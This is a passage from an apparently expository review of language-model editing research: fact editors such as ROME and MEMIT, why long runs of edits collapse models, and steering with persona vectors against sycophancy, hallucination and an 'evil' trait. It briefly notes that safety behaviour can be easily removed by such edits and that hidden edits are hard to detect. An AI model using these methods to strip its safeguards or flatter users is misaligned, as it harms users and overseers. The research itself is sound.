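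The results from Liu and colleagues are less uniform than their claim that every method collapsed on every collection. On Wiki-Counterfact, none of the nine methods led Llama to give the target word after "is not" more than about 8% of the time. The researchers also made 2,000 edits to each model, in batches of 100, before testing it, so some of the errors may come from the accumulation of edits rather than from any single one. Language models may also handle "not" poorly without any edits, and scores for edited models alone cannot show how many of the errors come from editing.

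In their other test, which avoids negation, the edited model had to judge whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. Merely linking the name to the word "English" doesn't help here, because the right answer is "true". On CounterFact, after MEMIT's edits, Qwen gave the new answer to 93.4% of the original prompts but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. The model was apparently calling many of the new statements false, as it would if the old fact still influenced its judgement.

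Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, call this pattern surface compliance. An editor gets a high score because the model reproduces the wanted words, while the information behind the old answer remains in place. They have the edited model assess the competing claims itself, in varied contexts that push it one way or the other, instead of asking it for the answer. For the Space Needle edit, such a question might be "Some guidebooks put the Space Needle in Seattle and others in Paris. Which are right?" They report that surface compliance is widespread even among recent editors that score highly on standard tests.

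A model's judgements are outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about what it has stored. But they fit Guo and colleagues' finding that some edited models still represented an athlete's original sport internally.

### Answers that the test helps to complete

When a model writes an answer, it reads each token it has produced before choosing the next. Many editing tests instead use teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester adds the correct answer to the end of the question, runs the model once, and checks which token the model would have chosen at each position.

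Suppose an edited model is asked "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola". The model might begin with "Walter". Under teacher forcing, that word is marked wrong, but the model is then given "Horacio" and may get "Coppola" right because it has seen the two names together. It would then score 50% for an answer it would never have given to a user.

The question comes from QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 ordinary questions. Yang, Sun and colleagues assembled it for *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) to test editing methods under realistic conditions. They edited three models one fact at a time, using only questions that the model had answered wrongly. Under the older way of testing, six editing methods succeeded about 96% of the time on average. When the models had to write their own answers, the average was about 39%.

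Two editors that store changes in added memory, GRACE and WISE, lower this average. Neither exceeded 22% on any of the three models, while the editors that change existing weights scored between 33% and 69%. GRACE succeeded in HalluEditBench, where Huang and colleagues repeated the exact question used for the edit. Yang and colleagues instead put a task instruction in front of the question, and GRACE's added memory often failed to respond to the altered prompt.

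Yang and colleagues then changed the test one part at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited question alone, with teacher forcing | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| A task instruction comes before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| The model reads its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
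| Another model marks the answer right or wrong, with no partial credit | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Teacher forcing hides some errors, but cutting off the model's answer at the length of the correct one hides more, because the model might give the right answer and then continue with something false. When one edited model was asked when April Fools' Day ends, its answer began correctly with "April 1st" but added that this ended at noon on April 2nd.

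Some of these failures are weak evidence of whether the model has the fact. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name. A user would still learn the right answer. The edit seems to have made the name so likely that the model could not stop generating it, which is a real but separate fault.

Some newer work has adopted the stricter approach. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses answers the model writes itself as one of its main measures. A lower score in such a paper may come from a harder test, so comparisons with older scores need care.

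### Answers that change with the wording

An edited model's answer may start correctly and then go wrong. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that common scores often depend on the first token, so a model can still score well when this happens. In one example, they edited a model to say that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams, and then asked whether Steph Curry, Thompson's teammate at the Golden State Warriors, had ever changed teams. The answer began with the team's name, as it had before the edit, so it received a perfect score for locality, which measures whether an edit leaves unrelated answers unchanged. The rest of the answer wrongly gave Curry a championship with the Toronto Raptors.

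To look for such problems on a larger scale, the researchers reworded each question in several ways and collected several answers to each version. They measured how much the answers varied when the wording stayed the same and how much they varied between wordings. The average of the two is the uncertainty U, and the effect of an edit is

ΔU = (U after − U before) / U before.

A value of 0.5 means that uncertainty rose by half. Uncertainty rose after single edits in every combination of model, editor and collection tested. For ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the increases ranged from 12% to 86%. AlphaEdit did best on Llama-3-8B, but still raised uncertainty by 31% on zsRE.

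The researchers checked the measure against human ratings of answers to 20 edited questions and related ones. After editing, the average rating fell by about 12% for AlphaEdit, 18% for MEMIT and 22% for ROME, and their increases in uncertainty followed the same order. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it covers only three editors and their ratings differed even before any edits were made.

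It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from damage to the weights. Uncertainty rose by 40% on zsRE with IKE, which puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt rather than changing the weights, though Gu, Zhang and colleagues group it with methods that update them. The increase may therefore partly reflect a conflict between the new fact and what the model learned in training, which any way of adding the fact could cause. Whatever the cause, the owner has a model that may give the new answer to one user and something else to another who words the question differently.

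### What the editors do achieve

These tests measure more than the editors' designers originally promised. ROME and MEMIT were meant to change the answer to a short factual prompt and its rewordings, and they do that well. Even in the last row of Yang and colleagues' table, each of the three editors corrected more than half of the answers that Llama-3-8B had got wrong, without retraining the model. When Huang and colleagues told edited models up to ten times that their answers were wrong, Llama3-8B and Mistral kept giving the answers edited in by ROME and MEMIT almost as often as at the start, although Llama2-7B did not.

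An edit of this kind may be enough to change one answer in a narrow product, such as the name of a company's chief executive in a customer-service system, if the owner can test the questions that customers usually ask. It is poorly suited to tasks that require the model to reason from the new fact.

Later methods try to close this gap. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to other facts that follow from it. This suits consequences that people can write down as rules, such as "if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling", but it cannot supply an answer where Hase and colleagues find none. The paper also describes work by Qin and colleagues that links successful ripple effects to similar gradients. If the gradients for two facts point in nearly the same direction, a change that installs one will tend to install the other. Two facts can be closely related in meaning without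 having similar gradients, which may be why so many consequences fail to follow.

MEMIT-LTI comes from research that attributes edited models' failures on multi-step questions to editors fitting the new answer too closely. It was one of the nine methods Liu and colleagues tested, and it made only a small difference to negation. Llama wrongly gave the target word on 66.9% of the negated CounterFact prompts after MEMIT-LTI edits, compared with 69.4% after MEMIT edits. On Qwen, MEMIT-LTI installed only 65.0% of the new answers, compared with 93.4% for MEMIT.

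Other researchers have moved from single answers to whole passages. Yang and colleagues mention AKEW, a test that gives the new information as ordinary text. A passage can include the context that Hase and colleagues say is missing from most edits, such as when something changed and why. That context could help a model connect the new fact to others, but neither Yang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested editors designed for passages, so their results do not show whether it does.

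Putting the information in the prompt remains a strong alternative. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) adds both the new fact and worked reasoning to the prompt, because edited models do worse on questions that require more steps. But the owner has to put the right facts in the prompt whenever they matter, and a user may be able to argue the model out of them. When Huang and colleagues tested models with repeated contradiction, facts supplied in the prompt held up poorly, though this method had been among the best at correcting the original errors.

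## Why edits disturb other behaviour and how the damage builds up

An edit that produces the right answer can still damage the rest of the model. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited several models one fact after another and tested abilities such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. Most methods did little harm in the first 20 edits, but some had badly damaged the model by about 100. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or its variant PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

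The edits targeted only isolated facts, but all the abilities that Li and colleagues tested declined to roughly the same extent. A few dozen edits also somewhat worsened the models' results on safety tests of truthfulness and the recognition of toxic text. The edits apparently damaged something that all these abilities depend on.

### Why keys overlap

Edits with ROME or MEMIT also change the outputs for other keys that overlap with the edited one, and keys overlap because of superposition. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network of three neurons. The network can represent three concepts separately by giving each its own neuron. To represent six, it has to use directions that are not all at right angles, so activating one concept slightly activates some of the others.

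The overlaps between keys can be small in a space with many dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.018 for the 3,072 numbers in a GPT-2 small key. A layer can therefore hold far more than 3,072 keys if overlaps of about 2% are tolerable. These overlaps cause little trouble while the model is only retrieving facts, because few concepts are active at once and the interference stays small. But an edit changes the weights permanently, and each further edit adds its own disturbance.

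Hu and colleagues extended ROME's formula from one edit to a run of n edits. By the end of the run, the layer's output for an unrelated key k has moved by

p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + … + pₙδₙ.

Here δᵢ, the residual of edit i, is the change that edit makes to the output for its own key kᵢ, and pᵢ is the fraction of that change that also reaches the output for k, as in the formula for a single edit. If k belongs to an earlier edit, only the edits made after it count, so the oldest edits are exposed to the most interference. The output for k is certain to stay the same only if every pᵢ is zero.

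Some overlap is useful, though. A reworded question about the Space Needle usually produces a slightly different key, and the edit carries over to it only because the two keys overlap strongly. Overlap also causes the edit's side effects, because the formula does not distinguish a reworded question from a question about another building with a similar key.

### How much real keys overlap

Hu and colleagues measured the overlap, p, between pairs of facts in models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3.1. They found overlaps in every layer of every model. Most were close to zero and the average was zero, but strong overlaps were more common than in a bell curve. Larger models had weaker overlaps.

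They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason long runs of edits fail, and that the interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. Their measurements suggest a more complicated explanation. If overlaps are positive as often as negative, the disturbances should partly cancel. Suppose every overlap is 0.018 in size and has a random sign. After n edits of equal size, the total disturbance to an unrelated key is typically 0.018√n times one residual, so it takes about 3,000 edits to disturb that key as much as a deliberate edit would. If all the disturbances pointed the same way, about 55 edits would be enough. Many methods fail within a few hundred edits, so a minority of strongly overlapping keys may cause much of the damage, or early damage may make later edits more harmful.

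An experiment in *BetaEdit* by Liu and colleagues tests the effect of overlap more directly. It took the key from the last token of the prompt rather than the end of the subject's name. That token is often a common word such as "is", so the keys of different edits overlapped much more. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B on CounterFact. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge, and "protected" means that each new edit was also designed to preserve the outputs for the keys of earlier edits.

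| Source of the key | Earlier edits | Success after 300 edits | MMLU after 300 | Success after 2,000 | MMLU after 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's name | Protected | 96.8% | 60.1% | 95.6% | 59.8% |
| Subject's name | Ignored | 79.7% | 57.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| End of the prompt | Protected | 54.7% | 49.5% | 0% | 10.0% |
| End of the prompt | Ignored | 26.3% | 46.7% | 0% | 10.0% |

The end of the prompt may also be a worse place to edit for other reasons, since ROME works best at the end of the name even for a single edit. But that alone would not explain why the whole model collapsed even with earlier edits protected.

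The result also shows a weakness in the standard tests, where every edit has a different subject. Someone editing a model to update a company's chief executive, headquarters and share price has to store all three under nearly the same key. By the formula above, each edit then replaces almost everything the previous one added at that layer. The earlier answer survives only if the search for the new value happens to preserve it.

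Comparisons between models of different sizes give mixed evidence about overlap. When Li and colleagues edited Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion weights, ROME damaged the larger models more slowly, as expected if their overlaps are weaker. The damage from MEMIT, however, did not seem to depend on size.

### Why the same change can matter more in some directions

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that the effect of a disturbance also depends on how heavily the model normally uses the direction in which it falls. They collect a layer's output vectors for n inputs, subtract the average, and use a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, to find a set of perpendicular directions. Each direction has a singular value s, and the typical size of the signal along it is s/√n. If an edit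 moves the output by c along that direction, the change relative to the normal signal is

R = √n |c| / s.

Suppose n is 10,000. A direction with a singular value of 500 has a typical signal of 5, so a change of 0.01 alters it by 0.2%. If the singular value is only 0.05, the typical signal is 0.0005, and the same change is 20 times as large as the signal.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of R, so its importance depends on how unevenly real models use their directions. The table gives measurements for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. The effective rank estimates how many directions a layer actually uses, and the condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest.

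| Layer | Effective rank | Condition number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,249 | 57 million |
| 10 | 3,099 | 40 million |
| 15 | 3,177 | 4.2 million |
| 20 | 3,258 | 75 million |
| 25 | 3,260 | 65 million |
| 30 | 2,066 | 128 million |
| 31 | 1,023 | 4.3 million |

Each of these very large condition numbers depends on the layer's single weakest direction. Single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so if the researchers used it, a direction tens of millions of times weaker than the strongest could be mostly rounding error. The effective ranks are less extreme, since most of the listed layers use more than three quarters of their directions, though the last two use half and a quarter respectively.

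The theorem by Ren and colleagues concerns relative fragility. They do not assume that the weak directions carry meaning or that edits tend to fall along them. A direction might have no effect on the model's output, in which case multiplying its signal by 20 would do no harm. They do assume that the layer uses its directions very unevenly, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions themselves stay roughly the same. Their measurements show that the third assumption fails during a long run of edits, because the weak directions shift quickly. They describe the theory as a hypothesis that further evidence could refute.

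After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the largest relative changes in layer 30 were indeed in the weak directions. To see whether these changes mattered, the researchers compared the median R with the edited model's scores at different points in a run. For ROME, a higher R was strongly correlated with worse scores on all four measures of an edit, with coefficients between −0.86 and −0.91. MEMIT showed similar correlations on three of the four. For AlphaEdit, none of the correlations was significant.

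These correlations are weak evidence that the distortion causes the damage. The published p-values imply only nine measurements per method, and both distortion and damage tend to increase as edits accumulate, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. A lack of damage cannot explain AlphaEdit's result, because a run of AlphaEdit edits reduced the locality score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before answering, from 15.5% to 8.0%.

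Reasoning can fail quickly as edits accumulate. In the same model, 10 ROME edits lowered average accuracy in mathematics by only 2.7 points, but 100 lowered it to nearly zero. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, this accuracy was almost unchanged, but the model's answers about unrelated facts were damaged, which a test of mathematics alone would have missed.

### Three ways to make a long run of edits

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues attribute the build-up of damage to how far the weights can move. They compare three ways of making the same edits. The first ignores past edits, as ROME and the original MEMIT do. The second protects past edits by adding their keys to the set of keys whose outputs it tries to preserve. The third produces the weights that one joint calculation over all the edits would give.

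They illustrate the difference with a layer that has only one weight. Suppose the original knowledge consists of one key, equal to 1, and every edit uses that key, with the target of raising the output by 1. The table shows how far the weight moves in total.

| Number of edits | Past edits ignored | Past edits protected | Joint calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
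| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

An editor that ignores past edits balances each request only against the original knowledge, so every edit moves the weight by half a unit. An editor that protects past edits has one more key to preserve at each step, so edit t moves the weight by only 1/(t + 1). Because the joint calculation measures every request from the original weight, ten thousand requests for the same rise act as one strongly supported request and move the weight by no more than 1 in total.

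Liu and colleagues proved similar limits for full weight matrices. After t edits, the overall size of the matrix can exceed its original size by at most

a × t if the editor ignores past edits,

b × (1 + log t) if it protects them, and

b if it matches the joint calculation.

The constants a and b depend on the sizes of the keys and residuals and on how heavily the layer uses its directions. Because a is inversely proportional to the smallest singular value of the preserved keys, weakly used directions allow larger changes here too.

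Protecting past edits is meant to preserve those edits, but it also preserves the model's general abilities. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues prove that protection reduces the total change to the weights, provided that the edits do not oppose one another. They also tried to get the same benefit by doubling the penalty on disturbing original knowledge, protecting randomly chosen keys, or removing the smallest entries from each change. All three methods somewhat limited the growth of the weights but made the edits less successful.

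Other researchers have tried to correct each change after calculating it. Liu and colleagues tested four such corrections on a version of AlphaEdit that ignores past edits. The corrections delayed collapse by a few hundred edits at most, because a smaller step in the wrong direction still adds to the previous ones.

### When models collapse

On Llama-3-8B with CounterFact, MEMIT without protection and AlphaEdit with protection both failed within about 2,000 edits made one at a time. Their success rates fell sharply, as did the model's accuracy at classifying text as positive or negative. Calculating 10,000 edits jointly still worked. MEMIT with protection lasted until about 6,000 edits, when the weights suddenly grew and the model failed.

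The logarithmic limit does not predict this sudden failure. In the one-weight example, the total movement with protection grows only from 6.5 after 1,000 edits to 8.3 after 6,000. Liu and colleagues point out that their proof assumes the sizes of the keys and residuals are bounded, whereas both can grow once the weights are damaged. Larger residuals lead to larger changes, which do further damage. The limits therefore describe the slow drift before a collapse better than the collapse itself.

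The number of edits a model can take also varies widely. The table gives CounterFact success rates from *BetaEdit*, by Liu and colleagues, for three methods that all protected past edits.

| Model and method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
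| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-J, BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT on GPT-J and far worse on Llama-3-8B, although its success rate on Llama-3-8B with the ordinary questions of zsRE was still 84.2% after 5,000 edits. After 300 edits, the scores were nearly the same for every method, so an owner could not have predicted these differences from them. AlphaEdit's design does not prevent such failures, because the directions it treats as unused are only approximately unused. Over 2,000 edits on Llama-3-8B, it often disturbed the preserved outputs more than MEMIT did.

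### Recalculating from the original weights

The repair that Liu and colleagues propose is simple. The editor keeps the original matrix W₀ and two running totals,

A = λ₁(k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₜkₜᵀ) + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ

B = λ₁(r₁k₁ᵀ + … + rₜkₜᵀ),

where each r is a residual measured from the original weights. When a new edit arrives, the editor adds one term to each total and sets the weights to

W₀ + BA⁻¹.

This is MEMIT's joint solution for all the edits so far. The editor can calculate it without storing old keys, and the totals take up the same space after 10,000 edits as after one. The order of the edits doesn't matter, because a sum is the same in any order.

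Liu and colleagues applied this version of MEMIT to Qwen3-8B, making 10,000 CounterFact edits one at a time.

| Edits | Success rate | Generality | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

This is a large improvement on total collapse, but a success rate of 91.3% still means that about 870 of the 10,000 new answers were missing by the end. Throughout the editing, about half of the reworded questions did not produce the new answer. The repair cannot fix these failures because it only reproduces the joint calculation, which has the same failures. On zsRE, the repaired method had a similar success rate after 10,000 edits, 90.9%, but a higher generality of 84.5%.

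Rounding errors can also make edits less reliable. A faster version updates the inverse of A at each step instead of recalculating it. This gives the same weights in exact arithmetic, but with single-precision numbers, rounding errors accumulated, and the success rate on CounterFact after 10,000 edits was 81.2% instead of 91.3%. The faster version took about 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, compared with 15 to 28 hours for five existing methods.

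The guarantee requires the keys and residuals to stay fixed, so the editor has to calculate them from the original model. It also requires the method to edit either a single layer or several layers whose calculations are independent. MEMIT normally spreads an edit over several layers in turn, and changing an early layer alters the keys that later layers receive. When Liu and colleagues applied their method across several layers in turn on Qwen3-8B, its success rate on CounterFact was 89.7%, compared with 92.1% for MEMIT's joint calculation. Calculating each new value from the current model raised their method's rate to 93.8%, so it still worked outside its guarantee, but only testing could show this.

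Some comparisons with other methods need care. In one table, Liu and colleagues report a 0% success rate for LoRA fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B after 300 CounterFact edits, while *BetaEdit*, which shares some of the same authors, reports 48%. LoRA's results evidently depend heavily on its settings, so neither figure can be taken as the best that fine-tuning could do.

### Why locality is so low

The locality score apparently counts how often the model's most likely answer matches the one listed in the collection, and the models often preferred another answer before anyone edited them. Liu and colleagues define locality as keeping the original output, but an unedited model would then score 100%, and their paper *BetaEdit* reports about 22% for unedited Llama-3-8B on CounterFact and 14% to 15% for unedited Qwen3-4B. A locality of 8.8% therefore does not mean that the edits changed more than nine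 in ten unrelated answers.

Results on Llama-3-8B support this reading. GRACE and SERAC, two methods that do not change the model's weights, scored 21.6% after 10,000 edits. The repaired version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8%, so by this measure it did almost no damage to the model.

The damage to Qwen3-8B is harder to judge because neither paper reports its score before editing. If it started at about the same level as the smaller Qwen3-4B, it lost roughly four in ten of its correct answers to unrelated questions after 10,000 edits. This estimate is rough, but a loss that large would be serious, and it would not be apparent from the two-point fall on MMLU.

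A low starting score makes the damage look worse than it is, but it can also hide some of it. If an unedited model gives the listed answer to only 22% of the prompts, an edit can change its answers to the other 78% without lowering the score. For example, the model might give a sensible answer that the collection doesn't list, and the edit might replace it with nonsense.

### Facts that really change

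*WikiBigEdit* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tests long runs of edits on facts that have really changed, unlike the false statements in CounterFact. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that editing methods typically degrade after only a few hundred edits if they ignore earlier ones, and that edited models have trouble reasoning with their new facts. They did not test their own repaired method on WikiBigEdit.

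Real updates are likely to be harder in one respect, because news tends to concern the same people, companies and countries repeatedly, so many edits share a subject and therefore a key. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues list edits with a shared subject as a limitation of protecting past edits. Testing 10,000 edits to 10,000 different subjects shows how many edits a layer can hold, but not how well it handles ten successive changes to one subject.

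### Undoing an edit

An owner who keeps a copy of the original weights can restore them, but this removes every edit. Removing one edit and keeping the rest is harder, and how hard depends on what the owner has saved.

With ROME, the owner can save each change to the weights and subtract it later. If no other edits followed, this restores the layer exactly as it was before the edit. But ROME calculated any later edits for weights that included the unwanted one. Subtracting edit i moves the output for a later key by −pᵢδᵢ, which makes it slightly different from the intended one. Removing one edit may do no noticeable harm, but removing hundreds could cause the same gradual damage as adding them.

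The owner might instead make a new edit that restores the old answer. Under ROME's formula, the new edit exactly cancels the first if it uses the same key, its value is the layer's original output, and no other edits were made in between. But an editor who only knows that the answer should be "Seattle" has to search for a value, and gradient descent will probably find a different vector that also produces "Seattle". The model then gives the old answer again, but the layer is still changed, and other facts about the Space Needle may stay disturbed.

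In principle, the running totals of Liu and colleagues make it much cleaner to remove an edit. An owner who has saved the edit's key and residual can subtract its terms from A and B and recalculate. If the two conditions of the guarantee hold, the result is the same as if the edit had never been made. This follows from the formula, but Liu and colleagues did not test it. For Llama-3-8B, the owner would have to save 18,432 numbers per layer for each edit.

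Someone who receives a model without such a record has a harder problem, because they first have to find out whether anyone has edited it. Liu and colleagues warn that hidden changes can build up over a long run of edits and be hard to detect or reverse once the model is in use. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues have begun to study this problem in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2026).

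## Changing traits and goals rather than facts

An owner may want to change a model's general behaviour, for example to make it flatter users less or act more cautiously. When ROME edits a fact, it gets its key from the name of the fact's subject. Flattery has no such key, because a model can flatter someone about a poem, a business plan or a wrong answer in arithmetic, and these prompts may not share a single word. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes personality as an enduring disposition rather than a feature of the wording.

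Traits are also harder to score than facts. A program can check whether an answer contains the word "Paris", but somebody has to judge whether praise for a poem is flattery or an honest opinion. Researchers usually have another language model score each answer, but these models make mistakes. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found answers that fully covered the intended topic but still scored zero for it. The right amount of a trait is also rarely zero, since a model that never agreed with its users would be useless.

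Most attempts to change traits use steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Steering leaves the weights alone, but an owner could build the change into the model permanently, because adding the same vector after one layer at every token has the same effect as changing a constant in that layer's output.

### The mouse and the cheese

One early demonstration used a maze-solving network with 3.5 million weights, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a mouse to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right region of the maze. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right, as if the network had learned both goals. In early 2023, Alex Turner and his colleagues tried to change these goals without further training. They computed a "cheese vector" in three steps.

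1. Run the network on a maze with the mouse at the start and the cheese in place, and save the activations about halfway through.
2. Do the same for an identical maze without the cheese.
3. Subtract the activations without cheese from those with cheese.

Suppose the layer had only two activations, (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it. The cheese vector would be the difference, (1, 1). If the activations were later (0, 0), subtracting the vector would make them (−1, −1), and the rest of the network would use those values. The real vector has 32,768 numbers. The researchers computed it with the mouse at the start but subtracted it wherever the mouse went, so the subtraction did not simply recreate the activations for a maze without cheese.

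The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. At the square where the routes to the cheese and the top right split, the median probability of heading for the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. A random vector of similar size made the mouse move incoherently, so disturbance alone does not explain the result.

Turner then made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with an altered copy in which a path led to the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards that corner, often even in mazes other than the one used to make it. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time produced roughly both effects. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks on different sets of mazes, and the cheese vector worked on 14 of them, though one of those results was ambiguous. The remaining network never went out of its way for cheese even before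 the edit.

Some of the results were puzzling. Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse keener on cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did not keep it away from the corner. A top-right vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. At 20 times the normal strength, the mouse's movements stopped making sense. Turner said he did not know why the method worked.

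Turner nevertheless conjectured that such vectors could "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties, without retraining the model". Alignment-relevant properties, such as honesty, affect whether a system does what its developers intend. To make a model nicer, for instance, an editor would compare its activations in two situations that differ mainly in how inclined it is to be nice, then add the difference to its activations from then on. In March 2023, Turner estimated a 65% chance that the technique could quickly change or remove such tendencies in language models.

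### Persona vectors

The basic technique carries over to language models. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues published an automated version, developed with Anthropic, that computes a "persona vector" for a trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) gives the details.

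1. A language model writes 20 questions that might bring out the trait, plus another 20 for testing. It also writes five instructions that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. For flattery, a contrasting pair might be "Praise whatever the user says" and "Give your honest opinion, even if it is unwelcome".
2. The model that the researchers want to steer answers each of the first 20 questions ten times under each instruction, which gives 1,000 answers of each kind.
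3. A judge model scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that did not follow the instruction or did not make sense.
4. At each layer, the researchers average the activations over the remaining answers of each kind and subtract one average from the other:

v = average with the trait − average with its opposite.

Averaging should cancel most of what varies between questions and leave what the flattering answers have in common. The resulting vector has several uses.

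Owners can use a trait's vector, v, to monitor a model. If h is the model's activation vector at some token, the product h · v is larger when the activations lie further along the trait's direction, so a rise in the product for a flattery vector could warn of flattery. The best large-scale evidence for this comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can pick out passages that contain a given concept. It measures the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. Vectors made by subtracting averages reached 0.942, slightly above the 0.929 for simply asking a language model. But most of the concepts were topics or kinds of wording, so the result is only indirect evidence about monitoring character.

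To suppress a trait while the model is in use, the owner subtracts a multiple of the vector at one layer,

h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, did this for sycophancy, which is excessive flattery and agreement, and for hallucination, which is making things up. They used three models with between 7 and 14 billion weights. Steering brought both traits below 6% in every model. The answers stayed coherent except in Llama-3.1-8B, where strong steering against hallucination cut the coherence score to 40%. But this was an easy test, because the models had shown the traits only 4% to 34% of the time to begin with.

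### Adding a trait to keep it out

The most surprising use is during fine-tuning. If the data may teach the model a bad trait, the owner can *add* the trait's vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. The vector is meant to supply the trait during training, so that gradient descent builds less of it into the weights.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by fine-tuning it on malicious answers, such as advice to break down someone's resistance by gaslighting them. A judge scored the fine-tuned model at 91.7 out of 100 for "evil". Adding the evil vector during training lowered the score to 33.3. With milder training data, the vector lowered it from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

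The protection also blocked harmless learning. In another run, Grant and colleagues wrote all the malicious answers in capital letters, a habit that a perfectly selective method would let the model learn. Without steering, 99.4% of the model's letters were capitals, compared with 50.8% with steering. Stronger steering prevented nearly all the evil behaviour but also blocked the capitals.

The researchers then looked at the gradients and found that ordinary fine-tuning on this data pushes the activations further along the evil direction. Adding the vector reverses this push, which may be why steering could also weaken the trait in models that already had it. However, removing that component of the gradient weakened the protection but did not eliminate it, so the explanation is incomplete.

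Results also vary a lot between traits and models. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, fine-tuning raised sycophancy and hallucination to between 89% and 100%. Adding the vector at the highest strength reduced sycophancy to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B but only to 76% in Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination stayed at 70% or higher in all three models.

### The cost to other abilities

Steering during training seems to do little harm to general knowledge. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength increased. Refusals changed much more. After fine-tuning on the hallucination data, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72.3% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Adding the hallucination vector at full strength during training had more effect on refusals than on hallucination. The model then complied with only 4.4% of the requests, but its hallucination score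 was still 77%.

This side effect was welcome, though part of it probably just restored refusals that the fine-tuning data had weakened. It could also have been harmful. With the sycophancy vector, Llama's compliance on the same test rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, although its result on a different safety test improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences like these may be noise. But the large differences show that an owner who checked only the trait and MMLU would have missed the edit's main effect.

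Steering a model in use can reduce its abilities far more. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a model with 9 billion weights solved 93.0% of a set of school mathematics problems without steering, 8.6% when one kind of trained vector steered it towards various concepts, and 88.6% when a prompt asked for the concepts instead. Its score on a short version of MMLU fell from 74.0% to 54.2% with the vector and to 62.1% with the prompt. The paper proposes applying vectors only to the prompt and not to the answer as the model writes it, and reports a better balance between steering and ability.

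Some of the safety behaviour that developers train into models depends on very few directions, so the same editing methods can also remove it easily.

### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

An owner could also just ask the model to behave differently. *AxBench* compares these options on two Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion weights. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the model has to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. A judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

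3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c),

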